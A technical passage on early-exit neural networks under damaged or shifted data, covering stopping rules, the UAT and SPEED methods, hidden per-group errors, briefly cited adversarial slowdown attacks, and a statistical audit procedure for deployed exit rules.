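Real rules achieved little of this potential. On damaged pictures, rules based on confidence, patience or similar training pictures were only about 1 point more accurate than the last layer. Their average distance from the ideal rule was 5 points greater than on clean pictures. They more often stopped before the first correct exit, and more often continued past a correct exit and then returned a wrong answer. Stricter thresholds reduced the first error but increased the second, so the distance from the ideal rule stayed the same.

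Confidence also became a less reliable predictor of accuracy at every exit. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar effect in networks without early exits, where calibration error rose steadily as the damage became more severe.

Mehra and colleagues found that training the network on randomly altered mixtures of each picture improved its calibration and made both kinds of stopping error rarer. Updating the network's normalisation statistics on the damaged pictures raised accuracy by about 10 points but hardly changed the stopping errors.

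A change in the data can make a network stop early more often or less often. Pacheco, Oliveira and Couto (2021), in *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images*, ran the first layers of a network on a local device and the rest in the cloud. Distortion lowered confidence at the exits, so the device sent more pictures to the cloud. At the heaviest blur, however, a network trained on clean pictures stopped on the device more often than one whose exits were trained on blurred pictures, and was much less accurate.

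In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) found that a captioning model exited earlier when they added noise to its input images. From the lowest to the highest noise level, the speed-up with Schuster and colleagues' stopping rule rose from 1.55 to 1.72, while the caption score fell from 39.1 to 31.5. A developer who monitored only speed would have thought the system was improving.

Confidence may also be the wrong signal for recognising unfamiliar inputs. *MOOD* (2021) found that deeper, more confident layers aren't necessarily better at detecting them. It chooses the exit by the number of bits needed to compress the image.

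### Adjusting the threshold during use

*Beyond Greedy Exits* proposes UAT, a method that adjusts the threshold as inputs arrive. During training, a small added component learns a reliability score $g$, which should be high where the exits' answers tend to be right. In use, the network multiplies its confidence $C$ by $g$ and stops when the product reaches the threshold.

The program chooses among ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1.0. After an input leaves at layer $i$, the threshold used for it earns a reward:

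$$r = C\,g - \lambda i$$

The constant $\lambda$ is a small price per layer. For the next input, the program picks the threshold with the highest value of

$$Q(\tau) + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(\tau)}}$$

where $Q(\tau)$ is the average reward of threshold $\tau$ so far, $N(\tau)$ is how often the program has used it, and $t$ is the number of inputs so far. The second term favours thresholds with few trials, so the program keeps testing alternatives. The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly.

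UAT needs labelled data to train $g$, but no labels in use. This saves labelling work, but it also means that nothing corrects $g$ if new data make it unreliable. Wrong answers with high confidence and a high reliability score earn a high reward, so the program keeps the threshold that accepted them. The penalty per layer offers little protection, because running the whole network lowers the reward by only 0.01. The averages also include all past inputs, so after long use they respond slowly to a sudden change.

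On the noisy pictures, UAT stayed close to the full model. The scores measure overlap with reference captions:

| Noise level | Full model | Schuster and colleagues' rule | UAT | Speed-up with UAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 39.1 | 41.3 | 1.70× |
| 0.5 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 38.2 | 1.77× |
| 1.0 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 1.81× |

As noise increased, UAT's gap with the full model shrank slightly, from 1.8 to 1.4 points, while the other rule's gap grew from 4.0 to 4.9. But most of UAT's lead over the other rule was already present at the lowest noise level, so much of it may come from the reliability score rather than the adjustment.

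### Declining to answer

A rule that only chooses when to stop must eventually return an answer. With selective prediction, the system can instead decline to answer and pass the input to an expert, which may be a person or a larger model. The share of inputs the system answers itself is called its coverage.

Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, built such a system, called SPEED, by adding a second small classifier to each exit of BERT to estimate how hard the input is. To train it, they ranked the training examples by the average probability that the exits gave to the correct label, and marked the lowest third as hard. The system sends an input to the expert if its hardness score is too high. Otherwise, it uses the exit's prediction if the exit is confident, and passes the input to the next layer if it isn't. At the last layer, the decision depends only on confidence.

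The hardness score is meant to catch confident mistakes. For example, the exits classified the phrase "a movie with two stars" as negative with an average confidence of 0.83, although its label was positive. The hardness classifier gave the phrase a score of 0.85, above every limit the researchers tried, so SPEED gave no answer.

SPEED needs labelled data for training and for choosing its thresholds. In use, it needs no feedback on the answers it returns, but it does need an expert, which the experiments assume is always right. The table shows averages over eight tests on familiar data sets and ten in which training and test data came from different sources:

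| | Familiar data: errors among answers | Coverage | New source: errors among answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, answers everything | 10.6% | 100% | 23.9% | 100% |
| BERT, declines if final confidence is low | 5.9% | 84% | 15.9% | 78% |
| SPEED | 4.9% | 86% | 13.3% | 79% |

SPEED had the fewest errors in both cases, but its answers were wrong 2.7 times as often on data from a new source, while its coverage fell by only seven points.

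Accepted answers can become much less reliable when new data make both the exit and the hardness classifier less accurate. Suppose an exit is wrong on 200 of 1,000 inputs, and the classifier misjudges 30% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. It then accepts 60 wrong and 560 right answers, so 9.7% of accepted answers are wrong. If new data raise the exit's error rate to 35% and the classifier's to 40%, it accepts 140 wrong and 390 right answers, and the error rate among accepted answers rises to 26%.

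SPEED ran 2.05 times as fast as BERT on familiar data, but the speedup is measured as if a declined input were finished, leaving out the expert's work. If the expert were a model that takes ten times as much computation as BERT, sending it 14% of the inputs would add an average of 1.4 full BERT runs per input, far more than the early exits save.

### Errors that an average hides

A rule can meet its target overall and still fail badly for some users. If it loses 30% of the inputs in a tenth of the traffic and 2.2% in the rest, the overall loss is about 5%. That tenth might be one language, one camera or one kind of question.

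Khazem (2026), in *SAFE-KD*, found such differences between classes. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, up to 12% of early stops were wrong on difficult classes in a set of flower pictures. Adapting a network to new data can also have uneven effects. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) points out that a higher average doesn't show that a method helps with every kind of damage, or that it never makes the original network worse.

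Averages also hide variation between batches. In *Calibration-Aided Edge Inference Offloading via Adaptive Model Partitioning of Deep Neural Networks*, Pacheco, Couto and Simeone divided their test images into batches of 512 and checked whether the early answers in each batch met an accuracy target. At a target of about 87%, an uncalibrated exit fell short in roughly 40% of batches, while a calibrated exit almost never did.

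Measuring results for each group takes more data than measuring the average. A random sample of 400 inputs contains about 40 from a group that makes up 10% of the traffic, enough to reveal a 30% loss, but only about four from a group that makes up 1%. The developer should therefore sample small groups more heavily and correct for this when computing the overall rate. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely, so the developer needs a correction like the one for testing many thresholds.

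### Inputs designed to mislead the rule

Some users may deliberately try to change where the network stops. An input that keeps the output uncertain at every exit makes the network run in full, which saves no computation and can slow the service for others. Mehra and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on these slowdown attacks, *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth*, by Hong, Kaya and colleagues. An input that produces high confidence in a wrong label makes the network stop too early. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) describes an attack that manipulates the choice of exit to leak private inputs.

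A loss rate measured on ordinary traffic does not bound the losses on inputs an attacker chooses. Limiting each user's computation and recording their exit depths at least makes unusual patterns visible.

### An audit of the rule in use

Served answers can't show how many correct answers the rule loses, because the full network never produced the answer needed for comparison. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a labelled sample of the traffic with full computation. A developer can do this as follows:

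1. Select inputs at random as they arrive, for example one in a hundred.
2. Let the rule stop as usual and record its answer, exit depth and signal. Then run the rest of the network and record the final answer.
3. Compare the two answers and check them against the correct one. Count an input as lost if only the full network was right.
4. Calculate losses and average exit depth for the whole sample and for each group.
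5. Recalibrate if the losses pass a limit set in advance, or if the model, its settings or the kind of traffic has changed.

The size of the sample depends on how small a change matters. To distinguish a loss rate $p_1$ from the target $p_0$ with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detection, the developer needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

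inputs. Telling an 8% loss from 5% takes about 380 labelled inputs. A 10% loss takes about 150 and a 6% loss about 3,100.

Auditing 1% of the traffic takes little computation, since it gives up only about 1% of the savings, and it collects 380 inputs in 38,000 requests. Labeling may take more effort, but to measure the loss rate alone, the developer needs labels only where the two answers differ, since an input can't be lost if they agree.

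Labelling some of the matching answers is still important, because the loss rate doesn't measure declines in the full network's accuracy. On the damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, even a rule that lost nothing would have been wrong about a third of the time.

Regular audits raise the same problem as repeated checks on sampled answers, and the betting method solves it too. The program keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 for each lost input and by 0.92/0.95 = 0.968 for each other input, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If the true loss rate stays at 5% or below, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the rate is 8% from the start, the alarm takes roughly 400 inputs on average. A long period with few lost inputs drives the score close to zero, which delays later alarms. Resetting the score to 1 from time to time prevents this but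 allows more false alarms.

Exit depth and confidence need no labels and respond sooner than measures that do. A shift toward earlier or later exits should prompt a closer look, but stable exits don't prove that the rule is safe.

When the audit triggers recalibration, the safest temporary measure is to run the full network on every input. The new calibration data should be collected after the change, because older inputs may no longer represent current traffic.

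### What to do when the signal is weak

If the signal is too weak to justify stopping, the system can run the remaining layers, pass the input to a larger model, or decline to answer and ask a person. *EERO* (2024) treats continuing as a form of declining, in which one exit rejects the input and passes it to the next. The options then differ in how likely the next answer is to be right and the resources it requires.

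Suppose the current answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the other options have the accuracies and prices below. Prices are fractions of the cost of one error, and the total is the chance of an error plus the price:

| Option | Chance of a right answer | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the current answer | 60% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Run the remaining layers | 65% | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Use a larger model | 85% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
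| Ask a person | 98% | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The larger model is the best choice here. If errors were ten times as serious, the prices would be a tenth as large in these units, and asking a person would be best, with a total of 0.05 compared with 0.16 for the larger model.

Running the remaining layers is the simplest option, but it doesn't help with futile inputs. A larger model may get some of them right, but it may also be weak on the new data, so its accuracy should be measured on the audit sample instead of a public benchmark.

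Sending inputs to another machine adds delay. In an experiment with a split AlexNet, Pacheco and colleagues counted a batch as failed if it took too long or missed its accuracy target. At an 85% target, the uncalibrated network failed on at least about 70% of batches regardless of the deadline, while the calibrated network's failure rate fell to about 10% when the deadline was generous. At a 75% target, the uncalibrated network sometimes did better under tight deadlines because it sent fewer pictures to the cloud and was still accurate enough.

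Handing inputs to experts works only if the experts have time for them. SPEED handed over 14% of familiar inputs and 21% of inputs from new sources, so a shift to new sources would give its experts 50% more work.
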